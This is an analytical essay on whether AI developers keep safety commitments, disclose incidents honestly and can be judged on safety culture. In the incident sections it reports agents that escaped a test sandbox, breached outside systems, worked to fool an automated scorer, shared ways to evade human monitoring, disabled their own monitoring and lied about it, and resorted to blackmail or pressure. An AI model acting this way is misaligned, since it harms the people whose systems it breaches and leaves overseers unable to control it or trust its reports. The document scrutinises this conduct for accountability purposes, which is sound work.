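Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, is less forgiving. He told Axios that all the companies give in to the same incentives, but that Anthropic is the most striking case because its leaders "always talk such a big game about safety". He also blamed the companies for the race, saying they had spent years stalling regulation. If he is right, Anthropic is partly responsible for the lack of binding rules. But his argument doesn't show that the original promise was insincere.

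Samin says people familiar with the thinking of Anthropic's leaders told him that the letter of the policy was irrelevant to the leaders' actual decisions. If the leaders thought this when they first published the policy, they were misleading the public. But the sources are anonymous, and the remark is undated, so it could equally describe an attitude that developed later.

### OpenAI's delay of Astra

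On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the "Critical" level for cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, "as required by the company's preparedness framework".

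Eleven days later OpenAI explained that it had paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time the company had paused any AI development over safety concerns. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. Its *Safety overview* (2026) said that it had significantly strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions. OpenAI initially limited the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*.

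Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on what it promised. Axios described a duty to slow down, which OpenAI did before it was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold. Fortune described a commitment to pause Astra's development once the model reached the threshold. A two-week pause in one kind of training meets that commitment only if OpenAI had the necessary safeguards in place before the rest of the work continued. Mostly its own staff would know whether it did.

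The delay is still decent evidence that the framework affects what OpenAI does, because following it went against the company's commercial interests. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its main rival wasn't stopping. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Helen Toner, who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, called the pause a positive sign. OpenAI may have had other motives. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought the effort was legitimate but argued that more of the company's researchers would have left without it.

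OpenAI announced at the same time that it was rewriting the framework. It said that most of the text dated from December 2023 and no longer suited the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Rewriting a rule just as it starts to bind looks suspicious, but OpenAI announced the rewrite and kept applying the existing framework to Astra. That is better than changing the rule first and then announcing that the model complies.

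Some of the new measures were also stricter. OpenAI now requires constant monitoring when it uses reinforcement learning on its most capable models, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed. Under Altman's 2024 wording, this could count towards the 20% for "safety efforts", though it would be much harder to count it as research into superintelligence alignment. The important question is whether the new framework requires more or less than the old one did before OpenAI continues training a Critical model.

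### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Sometimes a company and its critics disagree about whether the company changed anything. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" for cyber capability, one level below Critical. The Midas Project said the framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, in case the model acted against its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place.

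OpenAI answered that the framework required those safeguards only for models that combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It didn't think the model had that ability. It acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous and said it would clarify it. The dispute mattered legally because a new California law, SB 53, requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

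OpenAI's reading has some logic, since a model that can't work alone for long has fewer chances to misuse its skills. But OpenAI wrote the rule, so it seems fair to read any real ambiguity against the company, as courts often do with contracts. It would also help to know when OpenAI adopted this interpretation. If internal documents show that it did so before the model existed, this was bad drafting. If the interpretation first appeared when a finished model lacked the safeguards, it looks more like an excuse, though the people who adopted it may still have believed it.

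### How well do companies keep their promises overall?

Individual cases can mislead because critics choose the worst ones. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) covers all sixteen companies that made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, starting in July 2023, on matters such as security testing, protecting their models from theft and labelling AI-generated content. It breaks the eight commitments into detailed criteria and scores each company on what it had publicly disclosed.

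The sixteen companies scored 53% on average, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. The companies did worst on securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The average there was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

The scores measure how much evidence of compliance the companies gave the public, so they don't show that companies broke 47% of their promises. A company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it gets the same zero as one that leaves them exposed, and firms have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. The scores are even weaker evidence of deception, because they can't show what anyone intended in 2023. But the public has little reason to trust a promise that nobody outside the company can check, so a low score is a fair reason not to rely on the commitment.

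### Do the rules change because companies learn?

Companies defend their revisions by saying that they wrote the first rules before anyone knew what the dangers would look like. This is a good reason to change technical details. A developer that promised in 2023 to run a particular test may find that every new model passes it, or that it measures the wrong thing, and keeping the test would only waste time. The defence is weaker when a company changes a promise to stop, because that promise was meant to bind the company when stopping became inconvenient.

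Critics reply that most revisions loosen the commitments. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index, for example, accused four leading developers of "moving the goalposts", according to Axios. The critics are right about pause commitments. For safety frameworks as a whole, nobody seems to have counted every change, and Samin's list isn't a substitute because he was collecting loosenings. A full count would also include changes in the other direction, such as OpenAI's new monitoring and Anthropic's regular risk reports. To be useful, it would have to weigh the changes by importance, since ten extra reports don't make up for one abandoned promise to pause.

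The timing of a change may be more informative than its direction. If Anthropic had been equally likely to revise its rule on insiders in any week of the year, it would have had about a 2% chance of doing so in the week before a particular launch. So the launch very probably prompted the change. An honest company might also reread its rules just before a launch and find one unworkable. In that case, there should be records of engineers raising the problem and of someone considering whether to delay the launch instead.

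## Do developers report their tests and incidents truthfully?

Promises about safety do little good unless a developer reports honestly what its tests found and what went wrong. A report can fail in four ways:

- **A false statement.** The company publishes something untrue.
- **A misleading selection.** Everything the company publishes is true, but it chooses the facts so that readers come away with a false belief.
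- **A late report.** People learn the truth after they needed it.
- **No report.** People never learn the truth from the company.

Critics often call both late reporting and deception "a lack of transparency", but the two charges need different proof. To show that a report was late, a critic needs only the date the company knew and the date it told the people affected. A charge of deception needs more evidence, because silence may leave people uninformed without misleading them, and a false statement may be an honest error.

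### Late and missing system cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and published the model's safety report about three weeks later. An AI governance expert called the report "meager" and "worrisome" (Goldman, 2025, *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*). Google said the first release was experimental, which is a weak excuse because the public was already using the model. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model and didn't need one.

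xAI had less of an excuse in July 2025, when it released Grok 4 as its most capable model without a system card. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI in public. They worked for its competitors, but anyone could confirm that the card was missing. An adviser to xAI said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, so the missing card doesn't show that it skipped the tests. xAI published a card in August, about six weeks after the launch.

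Both companies then published their cards sooner. In November 2025, Google released one with Gemini 3 Pro, and xAI released one with Grok 4.1. Anthropic had published a 120-page card for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the same week it launched the model, and OpenAI published a safety overview of Astra in 2026.

### Selective results

When Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised that one of the models, Maverick, had come second on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta had earned that rank with an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version it released for download ranked about 30 places lower. The announcement mentioned the experimental version, but many readers missed it. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer. Meta replied that it experiments with many custom versions, and it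 denied a separate rumour that it had trained the models on test questions.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had recently left Meta as its chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. His remark suggests that the selection was deliberate. But LeCun led a separate research group, so he may have learned this from colleagues. His comments to the newspaper also did not support the rumour about test questions.

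In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but didn't say that it had paid for the test. Earlier models had solved about 2%. Epoch AI, the research group that built the test, didn't disclose until then that OpenAI had funded it and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open and said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure. It also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and an OpenAI researcher said the company hadn't used them in developing o3.

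The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch later tested it. The lower score doesn't prove cheating, because OpenAI had changed the model before releasing it. The original score may have been accurate, but OpenAI's funding of the test was still material, because most readers would trust a score less if they knew the developer had paid for the test and could see the answers.

Wired reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do. Tom Cunningham, an economist there, wrote when he left that his team was torn between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm of the company. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects. A spokesperson defended the team's work as rigorous.

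This kind of selection is hard to detect from outside. Suppose a company finishes ten studies with favourable results and ten with unfavourable ones, then publishes nine of the favourable studies and three of the unfavourable ones. Three-quarters of the published studies would be favourable, even if every one of them was sound. A list of the finished but unpublished studies, with the reason for shelving each one, would reveal the problem.

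### Do the test results support the conclusions?

A developer can report its test results accurately and completely and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked the safety practices of AI companies, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that developers rarely explained why their results showed that a model was safe.

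One of Stein-Perlman's examples was OpenAI's report on o3, which gave the results of four biology tests. The model did so well on one that the test was nearly too easy to be useful, and it matched or beat human experts on the others. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to give novices meaningful help in making known biological weapons, which implies that they couldn't yet. Stein-Perlman objected that OpenAI hadn't explained how it reached this conclusion or what result would have changed its mind.

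Suppose 95% of models that could give such help would beat the experts, and so would 60% of models that couldn't. Beating the experts would then multiply the odds of danger by about 1.6, the likelihood ratio. As long as dangerous models are more likely to beat the experts, doing so can't be evidence of safety. OpenAI may have had other grounds, such as the practical laboratory skill that written questions don't measure, but it needed to state them. In July 2025, it began treating a new product, ChatGPT agent, as "High" for biological risk as a precaution. This avoids the problem because the company no longer has to prove that the danger is absent.

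In its summer 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations as "low", up from "very low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Anthropic also said it was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". This admission is candid, but readers still need to know what would have moved the rating to "moderate".

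### What OpenAI knew about its agents, and when

Of the 2026 cases in which developers' agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) got into other people's computers, OpenAI's are the best documented. Critics often combine the time OpenAI took to discover these incidents with the time it then took to disclose them. The first delay mostly reflects how well the company monitors its models, which bears on its safety culture, while the second reflects its candour.

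| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When OpenAI recognised it | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Breach of an Australian Medicare data portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 23 September |
| Takeover of a German wiki | From May | Weeks before 4 September, according to anonymous sources | 4 September |
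| Unauthorised payment from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | Mid-October |

**Hugging Face.** OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, which detected the attack itself and announced it on 16 July. Forlini (2026) recounted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted the site on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents. It found the link to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed it publicly on 21 July.

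OpenAI took only one day, but its speed is weaker evidence of candour than it would be if nobody else had known about the breach. Hugging Face had already announced it and was reconstructing the attack, so OpenAI had little to gain from silence.

In its first account (2026), OpenAI said its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was true, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) later added that an internal team had seen agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet in late May. A monitoring tool also raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided that the test didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says the people who led its response in early July didn't know about the message board or grasp its significance. The first account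 was misleadingly selective if the people who wrote it knew about the May and June warnings, and only incomplete if they didn't. OpenAI did label its findings preliminary, and it published a fuller report five weeks later.

OpenAI's first account also appears to have contained a false statement, that the agents had broken in to get the test's solutions. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that OpenAI brought in, found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. This looks like an honest error, because OpenAI gave the reviewers about 1,300 records of the agents' activity and reasoning.

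METR said this access set "an excellent precedent", but OpenAI limited the review to 7–13 July, and its agents kept breaking into the company's systems until 19 July. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that three researchers had only a few days at OpenAI's offices. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that these terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. The reviewers' findings still deserve a lot of weight for the week they covered, especially where they corrected OpenAI.

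**Medicare.** Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and texts released in the Australian parliament. On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing past training and test runs, and had recorded it by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, at least 29 days after finding the breach.

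The government caused some of the later delay. OpenAI had emailed an address for security tips from the public, where staff first saw the message a day and a half later. Word reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

OpenAI said it had wanted to give a full account and needed time to investigate, according to Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026). That may well be true, but victims need to be warned before the full account is ready. Services Australia confirmed the security flaw only on 15 September, so other intruders could probably have used it throughout the weeks OpenAI spent investigating. OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and said it should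 have shared preliminary findings sooner.

OpenAI also decided that a fourth Australian case, at the Institute of Health and Welfare, fell below its disclosure threshold because the access "seemed consistent with public access". Information Age reports that the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data there. Both accounts can be accurate, but a threshold that excludes failed attempts omits useful evidence about how the agents behave.

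The strongest evidence that OpenAI withheld an incident concerns DseWiki, a largely dormant German site for programmers. Researchers found more than 15,000 edits by agents that were using the site to share ways to cheat on tests and avoid human monitoring. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks and kept it quiet (Seetharaman and Satter, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*). Four people said attempts to widen the company's investigation had met internal resistance, including from legal advisers.

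An OpenAI spokesperson replied, "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false." The software developer Simon Willison called this "quite narrow". The denial doesn't address when officials learned of the wiki. A lawyer could oppose a wider inquiry without discouraging anyone from investigating this incident, so the denial and the anonymous accounts could both be true.

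OpenAI confirmed the incident after the story appeared, but didn't say when it had found out. It said it had treated the wiki as a case of misalignment like others it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such cases. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* partly supports the claim about standards. It notes that a European code OpenAI had signed sets deadlines for reporting serious security breaches and serious harm, but that the wiki doesn't clearly fit either category.

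That is a reasonable answer about OpenAI's duties, but a poor one to give people who had asked directly. Representative Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach to ask about similar cases, and that it refused to answer. A refusal isn't a false statement, and OpenAI may not yet have known about the wiki when the two wrote. The date it found out would show whether it withheld what they had asked about.

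### Disclosures that hurt the company

On 16 September OpenAI published a policy for disclosing misalignment, along with its first six reports under it (OpenAI, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*). In one case, a model in training had written itself instructions to hide mistakes and invent missing data, according to *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI also wrote that AI companies hadn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

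A month later the list had grown to 19 cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that most dated from May or June and that OpenAI had not discovered or disclosed them until months later. The four newest cases all happened in June, and OpenAI didn't know about three of them until August or September. Poor monitoring explains more of the delay in those three cases than secrecy does.

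On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that the agents might simply have been too persistent, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

These disclosures are credible because a company that sells agents has no obvious reason to invent stories about their misconduct. But they are weaker evidence that OpenAI is open in general, because the list appeared only after Reuters had exposed the wiki. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers were also finding more sites that agents had used. By then OpenAI could expect outsiders to find some of the cases anyway.

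Outsiders can be more confident when two organisations with different interests describe the same event. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during its cyber tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of them and an OpenAI model took two. These are separate from OpenAI's 19 cases. In a July test, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

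The institute and Anthropic published separate accounts in October. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* said that no harm had resulted, and that when the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often if told its target was a real, unrelated person. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* noted that the test ran with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, but called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute had a reason to play down how it set up the test, and Anthropic had a reason to play down its model's behaviour. But the two accounts agree on the central event, so there is little reason to doubt it.

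### Why candour doesn't prove completeness

A company can truthfully report 19 embarrassing cases but withhold a twentieth or never discover it. Anthropic disclosed in July that its agents had compromised the systems of at least three organisations, but it hadn't named the organisations by late September, according to Smalley and Greig. The victims may have wanted privacy, but without their names outsiders can't ask them whether Anthropic's account is right.

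Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by comparing two separate samples, and the same method could test how complete a company's list of incidents is. In a made-up example, a company lists 19 incidents and outside researchers find ten on their own, four of which are on the list. This suggests that the list contains about 40% of all incidents, so the total would be about 48. The method assumes that the two searches are independent and that every incident is equally easy to find. Volunteers can search only the public web, so their findings are of little use for estimating the number of incidents inside a company's own network.

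Critics can also make the lists shorter by punishing companies for publishing them. When Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in a fictional test scenario, it received a backlash on social media, and Goldman worried that other companies would respond by disclosing less. A simple model shows when she would be right. Let D be what it costs a company to disclose an incident, H what it costs if others expose the incident after the company has hidden it, and q the probability that they do. Disclosure is the cheaper choice when

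**D < qH**

When H is $100 million and q is 20%, a company that cares only about money will disclose if disclosure costs less than $20 million. If public anger raised that cost, D, from $15 million to $25 million, the company would keep quiet. If volunteers then raised the chance of exposure, q, to 40%, the limit would rise to $40 million and the company would again choose to disclose.

Confessing to an incident shouldn't free a company from blame, but the penalty for hiding one should be clearly larger. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, for example, wrote in his newsletter, thezvi, that OpenAI had "done a good thing" by pausing internal use of a model and describing its problems in detail, but he still treated the model's behaviour as a fundamental failure of alignment.

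For the same reason, counts of published incidents are a poor way to compare developers. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an online catalogue, lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. A company that searches its records and publishes what it finds tends to appear more often in such a catalogue than one that does neither, even if the first company's agents behave better.

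## Can outsiders judge a developer's safety culture?

Critics often try to judge the habits behind incidents rather than count the incidents themselves. For that, they need to know how people inside a company behave when safety conflicts with a deadline. Regulators of nuclear power and aviation have tried to measure this for decades, with far better access than anyone outside an AI developer has.

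### Inspections and staff surveys

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wants to detect early when a power plant's safety culture is declining. Under a plan that followed a public meeting in November 2005, the plant's owner or an industry body assesses the culture, and NRC staff check the results against their own impressions. Those impressions are well informed because NRC inspectors work at the plants full time. The inspectors also track figures such as how often a reactor shuts down unexpectedly.

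The NRC pays particular attention to what it calls a "safety conscious work environment". *An Empirical Analysis of Human Performance and Nuclear Safety Culture* defines this as an environment where employees are encouraged to raise concerns with their managers and the NRC without fear of retaliation.

Lochbaum (2014), in *NRC and Safety Culture*, criticized this system because the commission's 2011 policy statement praises a good safety culture but doesn't require one. The NRC may also have a weak safety culture itself. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (2017) reported that surveys of NRC staff found an unacceptably high share who feared reprisals.

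Employers in many industries survey their staff about "safety climate", meaning how staff perceive the employer's safety policies, procedures and practices. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) combined the results of many studies of safety climate. It cites an earlier analysis by Sharon Clarke, which found that workplaces with a better safety climate tended to have fewer injuries later (a correlation of −0.33).

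That is a modest correlation. If both measures follow a bell curve, a workplace in the worse half for climate has about a 61% chance of also being in the worse half for injuries, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. A poor survey result therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5 as evidence that a workplace is more dangerous than most. A regulator could use it to help decide which plant to inspect first, but not to justify a verdict on the plant.

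Surveys also partly reflect past accidents. Beus and colleagues found that, for whole groups of workers, injuries predicted safety climate better than safety climate predicted injuries. The best predictor of injuries was whether staff thought managers were committed to safety. The link between climate and later injuries weakened as the period studied grew longer, so a survey from 2023 would be weak evidence about a company in 2026.

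A group's shared view of safety is also more informative than one person's. Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, found that the shared view had a stronger link with injuries.

These studies mostly count ordinary workplace injuries, which are common enough for statistical analysis. Nobody can run the same test on disasters that have happened once or never, which are the kind that worry many critics of AI developers. Carroll's *Safety Culture as an Ongoing Process* suggests a more modest use for surveys. It describes a department at a nuclear plant that treated a worrying survey result as a reason to ask questions rather than as a grade.

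### The Boeing review

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In 2020 Congress ordered a study of Boeing's safety culture in a law reforming how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, according to Koenig (2024).

An expert panel worked from March 2023 to February 2024. As it reported in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, it read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and the results of seven surveys that Boeing and two trade unions had conducted. It also held more than 250 interviews, each lasting at least an hour, with people ranging from production workers to senior executives and a board member, and with FAA staff.

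The panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. It found that Boeing's written procedures for managing safety reflected international and FAA standards, but that many employees didn't know what the procedures were for. Employees doubted that Speak Up, the company's reporting system, was really anonymous, and preferred to tell their managers about problems. The panel couldn't verify that anyone then recorded those problems and resolved them systematically. A manager who set an employee's pay could also end up investigating that employee's complaint.

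Boeing tracked how many people completed its safety training but not what they learned. Product safety accounted for only about 4% of the annual bonus award for 2022. When the panel asked for figures showing whether Boeing's efforts to protect its in-house inspectors were working, the company supplied none.

The review had limits too. Panel members signed non-disclosure agreements with Boeing and the FAA, so they couldn't publish the company's confidential information. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. The panel also put the burden of proof on Boeing. It reported seeing no objective evidence of a commitment to safety that matched the company's descriptions, which is a weaker conclusion than finding that Boeing had no such commitment.

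Boeing responded that it had taken important steps but that "there is more work to do", according to NTD's *FAA Expert Panel Finds Boeing Safety Culture 'Inadequate and Confusing'*. The FAA announced in *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) that it had accepted all 53 recommendations and was tracking their completion.

Outsiders who want to judge an AI developer lack most of what the panel had:

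- a law that required the review;
- interviews with staff at every level, including those who had no complaint to make;
- staff surveys, some of them by unions that the company didn't control;
- internal procedures, and the chance to ask employees whether they followed them;
- nearly a year to do the work;
- a regulator that could follow up on the findings.

METR and Redwood Research, which examined part of the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI's offices, had three researchers there for a few days.

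The panel's findings also show the danger of judging a company by its published rules. An outsider who read only Boeing's procedures would have seen that they followed the right standards but missed nearly everything the interviews revealed.

### What does the AI Safety Index measure?

The best-known substitute for such a review is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its summer edition uses 37 indicators in six categories. The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the categories they knew best. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each category, then averaged the six category results.

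These are the July 2026 grades for the five developers that face most of the allegations, from the Future of Life Institute's summary.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
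| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| **Overall grade** | **C+** | **C** | **C** | **D+** | **F** |
| **Overall score (maximum 4.3)** | **2.66** | **2.28** | **2.01** | **1.32** | **0.65** |

"Existential safety" covers preparation for extreme risks from future systems. DeepSeek and Mistral also failed, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-.

Only a few of the 37 indicators concern safety culture directly. The most direct is whether employees feel able to report concerns, which the experts judged from leaders' behaviour, outside evidence and past incidents. Several others are the models' scores on standard tests, and ten concern what a company discloses or supports in public. The institute acknowledges that focusing on what outsiders can document may undervalue safety culture.

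The experts could weight the indicators however they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means that every expert gave a C or that they disagreed widely. The letter grades can also mislead. OpenAI got a C for a score of 2.28, just short of the 2.30 needed for a C+, and one passage of the institute's report gives the grade as C+. OpenAI also got a C in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published a year earlier, when its score was 2.10.

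The institute says it can't verify what companies claim and must assume that their official reports are truthful. A company can therefore raise its grade by writing a better policy, whether or not its staff follow it. Disclosure may also explain part of the gap between Meta's grade and xAI's, since Meta answered the survey and xAI, for the first time, did not.

The index partly reflects the institute's own stance. It counts whether a company returned the institute's survey and whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. A company could have an excellent safety culture and still oppose that ban.

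These two indicators probably make little difference to the ranking. If the experts gave equal weight to the ten indicators in the information-sharing category, each would count for a sixtieth of the overall score. The two together could then add at most 0.14 points, which is less than Anthropic's 0.38-point lead over OpenAI. They could change xAI's grade, though, because its score of 0.65 is just below the 0.70 needed for a D-.

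The experts' worries about advanced AI probably affect the grades for existential safety most. Without that category, the other five average about 2.9 for Anthropic, 2.4 for OpenAI, 2.2 for Google DeepMind, 1.5 for Meta and 0.7 for xAI. Every score rises clearly, except perhaps xAI's, but the order stays the same. The ranking of these five developers is therefore more robust than their grades, at least for what the index measures.

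Mistral raised a different objection, telling Axios that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download and whose customers can add the safety controls they need. This may be a fair complaint about some tests of a model's behaviour, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has published no safety framework.

### Do other ratings agree?

SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit, rates companies' safety frameworks. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, according to Time. The institute's later ranking put the same companies first, second and last, but placed Google DeepMind above Meta.

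The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ratings share a source. SaferAI analyzed the safety frameworks for the institute's 2025 index. In 2026 the institute's experts did their own scoring, but still used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. Both ratings also start from what companies publish.

Some ratings with "safety" in their names measure how models behave rather than the safety culture of the companies that build them. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index is useful to someone choosing a chatbot, but a careless company can build a model that refuses well, and someone may eventually trick a model even if its developer was careful.

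### How does a developer behave under pressure?

Decisions that cost a company time or money are harder to fake than policies. Outsiders can sometimes see four kinds.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to check its latest models, compared with months for earlier ones. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

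Both accounts could be right. Automated tests can repeat known checks much faster, but they are worse at finding dangers nobody thought to look for. The number of days therefore matters less than which tests the company had planned, which were unfinished at launch, and whether poor results could have delayed the launch.

The launch date may also be the wrong deadline for outside testing, because employees often use a model before the public does. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI disclosed that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". No other company in the institute's index disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use, so it would be unfair to conclude OpenAI was the worst.

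**Safety staff.** Fortune reported in August 2024 that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on the safety of human-level AI, and that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher there, estimated only about 16 remained. OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record. In its 2025 index, the institute advised the company to "rebuild lost safety team capacity".

The loss of nearly half of a group is hard to interpret without a comparison. If OpenAI's other research groups lost 40% of their people over the same period, the explanation is probably something that affected everyone, such as rivals' pay offers, whereas a loss of 10% would mean something was wrong with the safety work in particular. It also matters whether the company replaced the people who left and whether their successors had as much influence. The reasons departing staff give are a separate kind of evidence.

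**Who can stop a launch**

The Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group. The institute also found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a launch without top executives' agreement. Its experts noted that Meta's framework gives the board no power over releases and that xAI's framework doesn't name anyone with authority to decide. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees its safety framework.

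A formal veto isn't enough if the person who holds it is afraid to use it. More than 1,000 Boeing employees inspect aircraft and approve designs on the FAA's behalf, and the law requires them to act independently of the company. Boeing reorganised to protect them, but the review panel found that the company could still retaliate through their pay or furlough ranking. Outsiders judging an AI developer should therefore ask who sets its safety officer's pay and when that officer last used the veto.

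OpenAI's delay of Astra is good evidence of care because the company gave something up by waiting, but it is only one decision. A list of every launch that a company's safety staff asked to postpone, with what happened each time, would be much better evidence. No developer is known to have published one.

### Meta's rules for chatbots

Occasionally an internal document gives outsiders something closer to what the Boeing panel had. In August 2025 Reuters reported on more than 200 pages of internal rules for what Meta's chatbots could say. The rules permitted the chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. According to Reuters, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

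Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said the examples were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them.

The document shows what Meta had told its staff to accept. A malfunction or a user who tricked the chatbot could explain a disturbing chat posted online, but neither could explain the permission itself. The document doesn't show how often such conversations took place. According to the document, the rules didn't necessarily describe ideal or even preferable answers, so it would be wrong to say that Meta wanted its chatbots to talk this way.

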